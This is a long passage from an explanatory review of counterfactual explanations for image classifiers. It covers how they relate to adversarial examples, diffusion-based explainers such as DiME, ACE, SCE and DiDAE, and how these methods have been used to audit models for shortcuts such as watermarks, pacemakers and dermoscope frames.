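The second difference Wachter and colleagues saw was that the altered images aren't quite real images. Researchers now usually describe this in terms of the data manifold, the small part of all possible inputs that contains the realistic ones. In a table of loan applicants, a person with five million pets is a possible row but lies far off the manifold. Photographs occupy a far smaller share of the space of possible images, because neighboring pixels in a real scene are strongly related. Setting an image's 150,528 values at random practically always produces static.

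Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) use this in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* to explain why people can't see the changes. They distinguish changes along the manifold, which people notice, from changes off it, which people don't. For two-layer networks, they prove that a larger gap between the number of input values and the number of dimensions in which the data really vary makes the model more vulnerable to changes off the manifold, without reducing its accuracy on real data. Real images hardly vary in those off-manifold directions, so a model can respond to them in almost any way without losing accuracy, and ordinary training does little to correct its response.

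### What separates an explanation from an attack?

If the two searches are the same, it is odd that one produces explanations for loan applicants and the other produces changes that explain nothing. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both of the 2017 answers. Against the argument about distance, they cite experiments in which changing a single pixel was usually enough to make a network give a wrong label. Such a change is as sparse as possible and visible to people, but it explains nothing. Against the argument about unreal images, they point out that photographs of printed adversarial images have still fooled networks.

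They argue that the difference lies in what the changed values mean. "Your income was too low" is an explanation because people know what income is and can argue about whether it should count. The redness of one pixel, or a faint pattern across all of them, means nothing to people. They suggest describing counterfactuals in terms of a network's internal units, if researchers can find out what those units respond to. In their hypothetical example, a picture labeled "building" would have been labeled "car" if the unit for hubcaps had been more active. They admit that such explanations are a long way off, since one unit that researchers examined responded to cats, foxes and cars.

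Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out how far apart the results of the two searches can be. Their theorems assume two classes and a score that is linear near the input, f(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights. With L2 distance, the 2017 search then changes the input by

δ = (s − f(x)) / (μ + ‖w‖²) × w

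Here s is the target score and μ is again the weight on distance. DeepFool changes the input by −f(x)/‖w‖² × w, and an attack by Carlini and Wagner changes it by c × w, where c is the weight the attack puts on its loss. Each method moves the input along w, and they differ only in how far. The two theorems put upper bounds on the distance between the counterfactual and each of the adversarial examples. The results tend to be closer together when the input is near the decision boundary. If the target is the boundary (s = 0), the formula above approaches DeepFool's answer as μ shrinks to zero. Pawelczyk and colleagues state a different value of μ because they dropped a factor of 1/μ in the appendix. For the horse photograph, the two results are only 0.08 apart even at μ = 1, while the change itself has a length of 1.29.

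They tested the bounds on income, bail and credit data, using logistic regression and a small neural network, and found no violations. They also ranked the features by how much each method changed them, then compared the rankings. For the neural network on the income and bail data, the rank correlation between the 2017 method and the two attacks was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same order. The correlation with these attacks was lower, at 0.63 to 0.70, for a counterfactual method that searches through a generator.

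None of these tests used images, but they support Browne and Swift's view. In a table of bail data, an adversarial attack and a counterfactual explanation change nearly the same features by nearly the same amounts. If one is informative, so is the other, because people understand the column names.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, isn't satisfied with this, because attacks exist in tabular data too. For example, an applicant might get a loan by claiming to have two more pets than she does. Freiesleben also rejects a definition based on aims, which others have proposed, because the same altered input can serve someone who wants to understand a model and someone who wants to fool it. Freiesleben's main distinction is that an adversarial example must be misclassified relative to its true label, whereas a counterfactual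 need not be. A classifier of handwritten digits that is never wrong would have no adversarial examples. One could still find a counterfactual for a given 3 by looking for the nearest image the classifier labels differently, which would really be another digit, such as a 9. A smaller difference Freiesleben notes is that a counterfactual must be the closest input with a different prediction, whereas an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purpose.

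The argument about the perfect classifier is sound but doesn't help much with real classifiers. Freiesleben explains why the nearest image with another label is usually misclassified. The training data cover a tiny part of the space of possible images, and the classes lie far apart in that space, so the nearest such image is probably of a kind the model never saw.

For someone looking for shortcuts, these definitions are unhelpful because the invisible change counts as a counterfactual and removing the watermark doesn't. A horse photograph still shows a horse after someone removes the watermark, so the invented detector misclassifies it. But this edit is far from the smallest change, so by Freiesleben's definitions the result isn't a counterfactual, and it is an adversarial example if the permitted distance is large enough. Freiesleben does accept that misclassified counterfactuals are useful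 for finding bugs, and a shortcut is a bug of this kind.

*Counterfactual Training* (2026) uses a criterion that suits an auditor better: whether people can perceive the change. Delzer and Bender also require that a counterfactual for an image not be too subtle. Whether a change is perceptible depends more on people than on the model, but so does whether an explanation is useful.

### But isn't the change a true fact about the model?

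One could reply that the counterfactual is valid because the model does respond to these patterns, whether or not people can see them. The patterns may even be useful. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes an influential 2019 account in which models rely on "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label on ordinary data but don't survive small changes to the input.

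The reply is correct, and an auditor can learn something from an invisible change. The size of the change shows how close the image is to the decision boundary, and therefore how easily the model could be fooled. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes today's large general-purpose models as also susceptible to imperceptible noise, so this is still a practical concern. The change also shows that the model doesn't judge images the way people do.

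The pattern might be a shortcut, such as a trace left by one hospital's X-ray machines, or a legitimate sign that radiologists miss, such as the texture of diseased lungs. The counterfactual doesn't show which, and an auditor who can't say what the pattern is will find it hard to investigate further.

The change also doesn't show whether the model relies on the watermark. Suppose a second detector has the same weights as the horse detector except under the watermark, where they are all zero, so its score doesn't depend on the watermark. For a photograph that the second detector scores at 5, the smallest change has an L2 length of 1.30 instead of 1.29 and looks almost identical. The only real difference is in the corner, where the second detector's counterfactual changes nothing and the first one's changes the pixels by less than a grey level. If an auditor magnified the changes a few hundred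 times, a blank corner would be a good sign that the detector doesn't use the watermark, but a corner that isn't blank would be very weak evidence that it does, because the rest of the picture isn't blank either.

### Why more images don't help

Averaging 10,000 counterfactuals would cancel random changes and leave a watermark that appeared faintly in each one, but the invisible pattern isn't random. In a linear model, the smallest L2 change to any image is the same pattern of weights, multiplied by a number that depends on the image's score, so averaging 10,000 of these changes gives that pattern again. The 2,000 watermark values receive 1.3% of the total change, which is exactly their share of the picture, and more images won't raise this figure.

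Counting how often each region changes fails for a similar reason. The smallest change alters every region of every image, so a table like Hinns and Martens's would list grass, sky, horse and watermark at 100% each. Looking for one direction that works for all images, as GLOBE-CE does for loan applicants, wouldn't help either, because the most efficient direction is the same pattern.

In the invented detector, the signs of the changes could reveal the watermark. All the weights beneath it are positive, so averaging the changes and magnifying the result would show a uniform patch in the corner, provided the signs elsewhere were well mixed. Patterns in trained models can be harder to recognize. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s and displayed the pattern of changes that damages it most. Adding or subtracting this pattern raised the error rate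 from 1.6% to 99%, yet they write that people can't readily recognize it as related to 3s and 7s, even though the digits are familiar.

Pooling the changes from many photographs can reveal the watermark if the model gives it much more weight than the rest of the picture. If the watermark's 2,000 weights were 0.1 instead of 0.01, the smallest change would move its values by 3.7 grey levels and all others by about 0.4. Nobody would notice this in a single photograph, but the average size of the change would be clearly larger in the corner, as long as the watermark was always in that corner. Pooling would not reveal a shortcut that moves around or is spread over many pixels with ordinary weights.

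In a deep network, unlike in the linear model, the smallest change varies from image to image, so averaging over images cancels some of it. Blaming a shortcut for what remains would be risky. Szegedy and colleagues found that a change made to fool one network can also fool another trained on a different subset of the data. If a change also works on a network that never saw a watermark in training, reliance on the watermark can't be the reason it works.

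## Does restricting changes to realistic images solve the problem?

When the smallest change to a photograph is invisible, one remedy is to allow only changes that keep the photograph realistic. A visual counterfactual explainer does this with an image generator, a second model that has learned from many pictures what realistic ones look like. To move a face out of the class "smiling", the search can turn down the corners of the mouth, but it should no longer be able to shift every pixel by less than a grey level. This helps a good deal, but the counterfactual now depends on the generator as well as the model the auditor wants to learn about.

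### How the explainers work

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the goal as

min over x′: d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) < 0 and x′ ∈ M

Here f is the classifier's score, positive for the original class and negative for the other, and M is the data manifold. The goal is the same as in 2017 except for the condition on M.

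Nobody can write M down as a formula, so the generator takes its place. Many generators turn a list of numbers z, called a latent vector, into a picture g(z). The explainer can then search over latent vectors instead of pixels. In slightly different notation, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, give the usual objective as

min over z′: loss(f(g(z′)), y′) + λ d(g(z), g(z′))

The software first encodes the original picture by finding a vector z that reproduces it. It then follows the gradient as the 2017 search does, but adjusts the vector instead of the pixels. After each step, it decodes the vector into a picture and runs the classifier on that picture, stopping when the prediction flips.

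*Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021) introduced an early example, DiVE. The paper reports that existing methods mostly exaggerated or reduced the attribute the classifier was supposed to detect. DiVE looks for other attributes that would also flip the prediction, since those can reveal a shortcut. The method in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2022) also follows the gradient in a generator's coordinates.

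Most later explainers use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. A picture with noise level t is

xₜ = √αₜ · x + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

where ε is random noise and αₜ shrinks as t grows. The explainer adds enough noise to erase the details but keep the layout. It then removes the noise step by step, and at each step the classifier's gradient pushes the picture toward the desired class.

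Ordinary classifiers can't classify noisy pictures, however. DiME, introduced in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022), therefore generates a clean picture at every noise level and computes the classifier's gradient on it. It starts at level 60, and generating a clean picture from level t takes t steps, so these pictures alone need 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 steps. (*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) puts the number at around 1,800.) If the prediction hasn't flipped at the end, DiME gives the classifier's loss more weight and starts again, up to three attempts in all.

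The same three researchers then introduced a more direct method, ACE, in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023). They place a filter in front of the classifier that adds a little noise and removes it again, then run an ordinary adversarial attack on the two together. The filter destroys faint pixel patterns, so the attack has to make changes that survive it. Afterwards, ACE restores the parts of the picture that changed little. Newer variants include FastDiME, from *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023), which needs less computation than DiME, and *MaskDiME* (2026), which uses the classifier's gradients to confine the changes to certain regions.

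### Realistic pictures can be adversarial too

Bender and colleagues argue that a realistic counterfactual can still be an adversarial example. A classifier's score has small local irregularities, and some of them occur among realistic images. For instance, the score might drop for one particular mixture of lighting and skin tone, although neither generally affects the score much. A search for the nearest image that changes the classification tends to find these irregularities because they are close to the original image.

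They therefore judge explainers by three criteria that Swartout and Moore proposed for expert systems in 1993. Fidelity means the counterfactual correctly describes what the classifier does. Understandability means a person can take in the change, which is easier if it involves few features. Sufficiency means the explanation contains enough information to act on, which usually takes several different counterfactuals for the same picture.

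There are two measures of fidelity. For the non-adversarial rate, Bender and colleagues train a copy of the classifier on the original's outputs (distillation), starting from different random weights, and test the counterfactuals on it:

NA = (counterfactuals that flip both the original and the copy) / (counterfactuals that flip the original)

The second measure, the dominant rate, applies when a classifier could use either of two features, such as a smile and a planted tag. It is how often the dominant feature changes in the counterfactuals, divided by how often the prediction follows that feature when the two indicate different labels. A value near 100% is ideal.

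The other two criteria need a list of meaningful attributes, such as the 40 labels of the celebrity faces that Goldwasser and Hooker also used. Let Δ be the list of changes in those attributes between the original and the counterfactual. Then

sparsity = 1 − (average of the other changes) / (largest change)

diversity = 1 − cos(Δ₁, Δ₂)

A counterfactual that changes one attribute by 1 and the rest by 0.1 has a sparsity of 0.9. The diversity of two counterfactuals of the same picture is 0 if both change the same attributes in the same proportions and 1 if they change unrelated ones.

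### The smooth counterfactual explorer

Bender and colleagues also built an explainer, SCE, to meet these criteria. It works as follows:

1. Distill the classifier f into a smoother copy f̂, using altered and blended training pictures and a network whose output bends gradually. This copy is separate from the one used for the non-adversarial rate.
2. Set z to the original picture x.
3. Add noise to z, let the diffusion model remove it, and score the result with f̂. Follow the gradient back through the whole chain and take a step: z ← z − γ∇(f̂ ∘ d ∘ … ∘ d)(z + ε). Here d is one denoising step and γ the step size.
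4. Undo any part of the change that repeats an earlier counterfactual of the same picture.
5. Reset the regions that don't need to change to their original pixels.
6. Run the original classifier f on z. If its score is still above a chosen threshold, return to step 3. Otherwise save z as a counterfactual.
7. Go back to step 2 for the next counterfactual of this picture. In the experiments there were one or two per picture.
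8. Group the changes from the whole dataset by direction, and rank the groups by the size of their average change.

Step 1 reduces the irregularities by using a smooth copy, which has fewer of them. Step 8 pools the counterfactuals so that an auditor can start with the largest kinds of change.

The tests covered two classifiers of celebrity faces, one for smiling and one for blond hair, and four settings with a planted shortcut. In two of these settings, a tag resembling a copyright notice appeared in the corner of the face images and was correlated with smiling. In another, a network had to judge the brightness of a small square but could use the background instead. The last used tissue images in which the hospital indicated whether there was a tumor. Each table cell gives the percentage of images for which the explainer flipped the prediction, then the non-adversarial rate of those flips.

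| Classifier | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 99.0 / 98.0 | 100.0 / 91.0 | 100.0 / 78.0 | 81.0 / 92.6 |
| Blond hair | 51.0 / 80.4 | 92.0 / 64.1 | 75.0 / 52.3 | 91.0 / 97.8 |
| Smiling, with tag (ResNet-18) | 34.0 / 55.9 | 88.5 / 12.4 | 57.5 / 14.8 | 94.0 / 100.0 |
| Smiling, with tag (transformer) | 59.0 / 54.6 | 90.0 / 15.6 | 75.0 / 10.7 | 66.5 / 63.9 |
| Squares | 3.4 / 100.0 | 31.9 / 28.4 | 24.0 / 36.7 | 100.0 / 96.1 |
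| Tissue | 56.5 / 29.2 | 93.0 / 44.6 | 77.5 / 60.0 | 53.0 / 100.0 |

Multiplying the two numbers gives the share of all pictures where the prediction flips and the flip also holds in the copy. On the ordinary smiling classifier, SCE comes last at 75%, behind ACE (97%), DiME (91%) and FastDiME (78%). With the tag and the ResNet-18, SCE leads by a wide margin at 94%, while DiME scores 11% even though it flips nearly nine predictions in ten. ACE's perfect rate on the squares means little because it flipped only 3.4% of them.

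The squares show how misleading realistic counterfactuals can be. The network had learned to use the background, but the dominant rate was 0% for DiME and 7% for FastDiME, compared with 104% for SCE. An auditor who pooled the DiME and FastDiME counterfactuals would have had almost no reason to suspect the background.

SCE had the highest diversity in all six settings. With the tag, SCE scored 31% and 23%, while the other methods never exceeded 2%. Overall, SCE's sparsity was about the same as ACE's. Bender and colleagues also tested SCE on the squares with one part removed at a time. Without the generator, the non-adversarial rate fell from 96% to 41%, so realism did help. Without the smooth copy, only 2% of the predictions flipped.

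### Can the non-adversarial rate discard a real quirk?

If the copy, which has different weights, changes its prediction in the same way, the flip probably isn't an accident of the audited model's exact weights. But a flip that fails on the copy is still valid for the original, which is the model the auditor is examining. If that model is in use, flips that depend on its exact weights affect people too.

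This is less of a problem for shortcuts than it first appears. Shortcuts come from the training data, and the copy is trained on the original model's answers, so it should learn any reliance on a watermark if the pictures used for distillation include enough examples with and without one. If watermarks are rare or missing in those pictures, the copy may not learn to use them, and the test would then discard a correct counterfactual.

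The test can also discard a counterfactual because its change is minimal. With the invented horse detector, fading the watermark by a quarter lowered the photograph's score from 5 to 0, just enough to change the answer. Suppose a copy of the detector relies on the watermark equally but scores the same photograph at 6. The fading lowers its score to 1, so its answer is still "horse" and the counterfactual counts as adversarial. Removing the whole watermark would have changed both detectors' answers. When a counterfactual fails the test, it is therefore worth trying a larger version of the same change.

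The opposite error also occurs, because some meaningless patterns fool many networks at once, as Szegedy and colleagues found, and so pass the test. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) points out this problem with the group's own measure. In that paper's tests on blond hair, SCE had a non-adversarial rate of 96.5%, but it often achieved this by painting masks and textures onto faces. The 2025 paper had presented similar pictures, with heavy makeup covering a smile or black color outlining a face, as different strategies of the classifier.

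SCE may also have an advantage in this test because it searches on one distilled copy and is scored on another, so it selects changes that survive distillation. Bender, Kunz and colleagues now rely mainly on whether adding the counterfactuals to the classifier's training data improves it, since meaningless patterns would not.

### When the picture shows the generator's habits

Even a flip that holds in every copy can mislead the auditor if some of the changes to the image come from the generator rather than the classifier. According to *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), it can be hard to separate the effects of the classifier's decision boundary from those of what the generator has learned about how images look and from chance effects of the search.

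Some changes to an image have nothing to do with the classifier. In their paper on ACE, Jeanneret and colleagues mention that removing noise from a face may alter the hairstyle while the search is trying to change the smile. They restore such parts of the picture, reasoning that hair presumably has no relation to smiling. But an auditor would want to find out whether the classifier uses hair. One control is to run the generator on the same pictures with the classifier's gradient switched off and see how often the hair changes anyway.

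That control wouldn't catch features that the generator changes together, as may have happened with lipstick and makeup in Goldwasser and Hooker's pictures. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) reports that edits to a smile, eye color or hair often also change clothing or background. In an invented example of how this happens, a classifier's score for "blond" depends only on how blond the hair is, and the generator has two controls. Turning the first up by 1 raises blondness and makeup by 1 each, because the two went together in the generator's training pictures. Turning the second up by 1 raises only blondness, by 0.2. A gradient search turns each control in proportion to its effect on the score. To lower blondness by 1, it turns the first down by 0.96 and the second down by 0.19, which also lowers makeup by 0.96.

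The classifier doesn't respond to makeup, but makeup would change almost as much as hair in every counterfactual, and pooling more faces wouldn't help the auditor separate the two. Changing only the makeup and rerunning the classifier would show that makeup doesn't affect the output.

The generator can also hide a shortcut. If a watermark appears in very few of its training pictures, it may never learn to draw one, and then no latent vector puts a watermark on a zebra. Taking one off a horse should be easier, because the generator only has to fill the corner with ordinary grass. Fine detail can be lost even when it is common. ACE's filter removes faint, fine-grained patterns because adversarial noise consists of them, but a particular X-ray machine might leave such patterns too. The planted tag is an easier test in this respect, because it is a visible object and smiling is common enough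 that the generator's training pictures presumably included many tags.

Some explainers add a third model. According to *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025), DVCE compares the gradient of the audited classifier with that of another classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks. When the two gradients point in very different directions, DVCE mainly follows that of the added classifier. The changes are easier to recognize, but in those cases they largely reflect the added classifier rather than the audited one.

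### Editing the features of a foundation model

SCE keeps features apart by region, so it can separate a hat from a bow tie but not a person's apparent sex from the rest of the face. The October 2026 paper tries to separate such overlapping features with visual foundation models. These are large networks, trained on very broad collections of pictures, that other systems build on. One of them is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with text.

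The method, called DiDAE, leaves the foundation model unchanged and uses it to turn a picture into a vector z. A "dictionary" supplies directions in that vector space, each meant to stand for one feature. If cₖ is the amount of feature k in the picture and vₖ its direction, the edit is

z′ = z + (cₖ′ − cₖ) vₖ

The new amount cₖ′ is the highest or lowest value of that feature in a set of validation pictures. The software fits a linear model that approximates the audited classifier and uses it to choose the value that moves toward the other class. An earlier version, *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026), could reverse the sign of cₖ instead, but this fixed rule changes some pictures too little and pushes others outside the range of the data. Once cₖ′ is set, a diffusion model generates the picture for z′, starting from a stored code that reproduces the original when z is unchanged.

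The directions can come from labeled attributes, the axes along which the vectors vary most, or a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each vector with a few features from a very long list. Bender, Kunz and colleagues used CLIP for faces and everyday photographs, PLIP for tissue, and a small ResNet-18 for synthetic pictures. The classifier audited in the main comparison was a separate ResNet-18.

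DiDAE is fast because it needs no gradients or repeated search. The table compares it with SCE on one A100 graphics processor. The sparsity formula differs from the 2025 one, but a higher score still means fewer features changed.

| Pictures | Counterfactuals per second, DiDAE / SCE | Diversity (%), DiDAE / SCE | Sparsity (%), DiDAE / SCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 47.8 / 0.02 | 66.1 / 73.3 | 75.5 / 84.0 |
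| Blond hair | 14.3 / 0.02 | 71.8 / 22.8 | 61.1 / 29.5 |
| Tissue | 0.35 / 0.02 | 7.9 / 0.0 | 31.5 / 16.3 |

Speed matters a great deal when pooling counterfactuals. At these rates, 10,000 faces take about 12 minutes with DiDAE and almost six days with SCE. The advantage is much smaller for tissue, where FastDiME was slightly faster than DiDAE at 0.43 per second.

DiDAE separated features well on faces. One edit changed hair color and another changed apparent sex, whereas a method with a single direction per classifier changed hair, makeup and sex together. The scores on faces are somewhat inflated because the network that measured the changes had learned from the same labels as the dictionary, as the paper acknowledges. On tissue, where the dictionary came from a sparse autoencoder, the two counterfactuals of a picture usually changed nearly the same thing. On the squares, diversity varied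 too much between repeated runs for the difference from SCE to be meaningful. The clearest demonstration used synthetic pictures, each containing about four of 1,000 possible three-digit numbers. Turning off one feature removed the matching number and left its neighbors intact.

Changing one feature at a time makes the prediction less likely to flip. The face classifier relied on both hair color and apparent sex, so after an edit to one, the other still indicated the original class, and the prediction flipped only about half the time. DiDAE produced a flip that also held in the copy for 59% of the faces, compared with 96.5% for SCE.

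The method also can't edit what its foundation model leaves out. The stored code carries whatever z doesn't determine, such as pose, layout and texture. DiDAE copies this code into every counterfactual, so a shortcut that exists only there would remain. With everyday photographs, the generator also makes large unintended changes. In pictures of railway cars, edits along a direction named "tracks" often rebuilt the whole scene instead of adding rails. The paper suggests that such photographs are too varied for a straight path to lead from one realistic picture to another, but doesn't test this.

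### Faithful or plausible first?

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, distinguish two standards for a counterfactual with target class y′:

plausible: x′ ~ p(x | y′)  faithful: x′ ~ p_θ(x | y′)

The first means that x′ could be a real member of the class. The second means that x′ fits what the model, with its weights θ, has learned about the class. In the paper's example, three methods each turned a handwritten 9 into a 7, and the classifier labeled all three results as 7s with high confidence. One looked almost the same as the original, one looked like an adversarial example, and the one made with a generator looked much more like a 7. But the generator supplied that realism, so we can't tell from that image whether the classifier has learned what a 7 looks like.

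They want counterfactuals to be faithful first, and only as plausible as the model permits. To measure faithfulness, they draw sample pictures from the classifier by starting with a random picture and repeatedly adjusting it, with some added noise, to raise the score for the target class. The farther a counterfactual lies from these samples, the less faithful it is. Their method uses no generator, and adds one term that favors high scores for the target class and another that penalizes uncertain predictions.

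However, what a model has learned may be unreadable, like the invisible patterns. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) also put faithfulness first in *Looking in the Mirror*, but they still ran into this problem. Their method finds a counterfactual by moving straight across the decision boundary in the classifier's internal features, then uses a generator to turn the result into a picture. When they trained the generator to stay close to the original picture, it learned to flip the prediction with invisible noise, so they had to loosen that requirement.

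Cao and colleagues argue that counterfactuals should be plausible. A search for one usually stops once it crosses the classifier's learned boundary, which may come before the true boundary between the classes. The result can be a "6" that lacks the features of a real 6, which would mislead someone who wants to learn what distinguishes the classes. Their method therefore continues to a typical member of the new class. This suits scientists who study galaxies better than auditors, because shortcuts show up in the gap between the two boundaries. If removing a watermark is enough to stop a classifier from recognizing a horse, an auditor would miss this in a counterfactual that turns the horse into a zebra.

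Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*. They hold features unrelated to the true label fixed, even though they accept that the classifier may rely on them. They consider changes to such features unhelpful to users, but those changes are the important ones for an auditor. In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) avoid the classifier's shortcuts by leaving the classifier out and learning the difference between, say, healthy and diseased scans from the data. Their images may be useful to doctors, but they can't reveal whether a classifier uses a shortcut, because they would be the same either way.

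Faithfulness has to come before realism when the goal is to find shortcuts. In the 2025 paper, Bender and colleagues similarly prefer a poor picture that correctly reveals the features used over a good one that doesn't. *Counterfactual Training* tries to avoid the choice by training models whose faithful counterfactuals are also plausible, but this doesn't help with a model that already exists.

Realism still matters because, as Jeanneret and colleagues argue, unrealistic artifacts make a flip ambiguous. The blurred rocks in Hinns and Martens's test had the same problem. A sensible compromise is to use the generator to find a possible cue, then test that cue without the generator. If the counterfactuals keep removing a tag, the auditor can run a removal test on the original photographs by painting over only the tag.

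## Have counterfactuals found real shortcuts in image models?

A tag in the corner of a photograph is easy to paint over, but painting over a pacemaker in a chest X-ray leaves a hole where the ribs and lung should be, so many tests on medical images use a generator to make the edit. These tests have confirmed that image models rely on several shortcuts, including a few that nobody planted. But the researchers nearly always had a particular cue in mind before making the first counterfactual, so the tests are much better evidence that counterfactuals can confirm a shortcut than that they can discover one.

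### Black frames around skin lesions

In an early case, *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach* (Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch, 2020) examined a network that sorted photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant. There was reason to distrust the data because, in an earlier study it cites, a network trained on photographs with the lesion blacked out still reached an AUC above 0.73. To find out why, Mikołajczyk and colleagues made a heatmap for each photograph, used software to sort the photographs and heatmaps into four groups by similarity, and looked through the groups. One consisted mostly of photographs with a black frame, which some skin microscopes leave around the image, and another contained many photographs with a ruler.

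Removing frames and rulers cleanly was too difficult, so they tested the effect of inserting them into images of 884 lesions. For comparison, they also inserted red circles, which don't occur in the data. The frame changed the network's score by 31 to 32 percentage points on average, mostly toward "malignant". The ruler changed it by 1 to 2 points, about the same as the red circle.

With the frame added, the number of benign lesions classified as malignant rose from 31 to 228. The increase of 197 is 22% of the 884 lesions, but the paper describes the 884 as a mix of benign and malignant lesions, so the share of benign lesions that changed classification may be higher.

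This is good evidence that the network relied on the frames, which nobody had planted. The red circles show that it doesn't react this way to every added object. But a circle is much smaller than a frame, so a frame in another color would have been a fairer comparison. The test also counts against the suspicion that the network relied on rulers, which had no more effect on average than the circles. However, the idea that frames might matter came from the heatmaps and from earlier researchers who had looked through the photographs by hand.

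### Taking out a pacemaker

The diffusion method FastDiME can remove cues that are harder to edit. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* trains a separate classifier to recognize a suspected cue, such as a pacemaker. This classifier guides the generator until the pacemaker disappears from an X-ray, or appears in one that had none, while a mask limits the changes to a small region. The paper then runs the disease classifier on both versions and compares its confidence.

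The procedure is a removal and insertion test in which a generator edits the X-ray. The search tries to change the pacemaker, not the disease classifier's output, so the edited X-ray isn't a counterfactual explanation of the diagnosis. The test can measure the classifier's reliance on a cue that someone has already named, but it can't be used to find new cues.

To check the procedure, the researchers built three training sets that varied how strongly a pacemaker predicted an enlarged heart. In the first, every patient with an enlarged heart had a pacemaker and none of the other patients did. In the second, 75% of the patients with an enlarged heart had one, compared with 25% of the others. In the third, both figures were 50%, so the pacemaker didn't help predict the label. They did the same for chest drains and collapsed lungs, ruler marks and malignant skin lesions, and smiles and age. The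 cues were real and already suspected of being shortcuts, but the researchers created the correlations by choosing which images to include.

The table shows the average change in the classifier's confidence for each of the three training sets.

| Label and cue | Cue removed (100% / 75% / 50%) | Cue inserted (100% / 75% / 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | −0.40 / −0.14 / +0.01 | +0.26 / +0.03 / +0.02 |
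| Collapsed lung, chest drain | −0.04 / −0.01 / +0.01 | +0.22 / +0.10 / +0.02 |
| Malignant lesion, ruler marks | −0.15 / −0.01 / +0.04 | +0.20 / +0.09 / +0.03 |
| Age, smile | −0.36 / −0.18 / −0.09 | +0.27 / +0.04 / −0.04 |

The changes generally shrink as the correlation weakens, as they should if the test measures reliance. But removal alone would have been misleading for chest drains. When the drain matched the diagnosis perfectly in training, removing it lowered the classifier's confidence by only 0.04, while inserting one raised it by 0.22. The classifier had clearly learned something connected with drains, because its AUC fell from 0.98 on test data with the same correlation to 0.65 on balanced data. Removal may have had little effect because the generator left traces of the drain, or because the classifier also used other signs that accompany one. At 75%, removing drains or rulers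 had almost no effect, and only insertion suggested a shortcut.

The researchers also report the average size of the change, regardless of direction. For pacemakers it was 0.36, 0.15 and 0.12. The 0.12 is a baseline, because it comes from the classifier that was not expected to use pacemakers. The 0.15 is only 0.03 higher, so it is much weaker evidence than it would seem on its own.

A generator trained on biased images might remove signs of disease along with the pacemaker. But for all four cues, the classifiers trained on balanced data had an AUC on the edited images within 0.04 of their AUC on the originals, so the edits seem to have left most signs of the disease (or of age) in place.

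### Hospitals and camera angles

A scan contains no single object that a generator could remove to erase the effect of the site where it was taken. Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, therefore edited the classifier's internal values instead of the image. Their data were brain scans of 835 people, 426 with Parkinson's disease, from nine sites. They used a generative model to estimate what the values in the network's second-to-last layer would have been without the site's influence. Removing that influence lowered the AUC from 0.74 to 0.65, while removing the influence of the person's sex changed it by only 0.004.

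Nobody planted this shortcut, though the researchers chose site and sex in advance as attributes to test. The evidence for site is fairly strong, since the network lost more than a third of its advantage over chance (0.09 of 0.24) when site was removed. But if the sites treat different kinds of patients, removing site may also remove real signs of disease, which could explain some of the loss.

Vigneshwaran and colleagues conclude from the second result that the network didn't use sex as a shortcut. That is reasonable if a shortcut has to improve performance, but the network's outputs could still have depended on sex. If removing sex raised some patients' scores and lowered others', the AUC could stay the same even though many individual predictions changed.

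For cues that affect the whole image, a generator can redraw all of it. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* tested classifiers with a planted correlation between fluid around the lungs and the X-ray's view. They often changed their answer about fluid when the generator redrew an X-ray from the other view. The paper also reports how well the generator preserves everything else. After it changed the view, a separate classifier detected the new view in 99.6% of cases but agreed with the original label for fluid in only 72.6%. Some of these disagreements are presumably the separate classifier's own errors. But if the generator sometimes adds or removes fluid, some of the changed answers are correct and not the result of a shortcut.

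### Models that other groups had released

In most of these tests, the researchers trained the classifiers themselves. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) came closer to an outside audit by testing four existing chest X-ray models, including two foundation models, Ark+ and ElixrB. Cooke and colleagues suspected that such models treat one disease as a sign of others, because sick patients in the training data often have several at once.

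The image editor RoentMod adds a condition to an existing X-ray from a text description. For each patient with a normal X-ray, it made six edited versions, each with one added condition, such as a lung mass or pneumonia. The models scored both the original and the edited X-rays. Each added condition also raised the scores for conditions that had not been added. Ark+ was the least affected, but an added lung mass still raised its scores for the other conditions by 20 to 58 percentile points.

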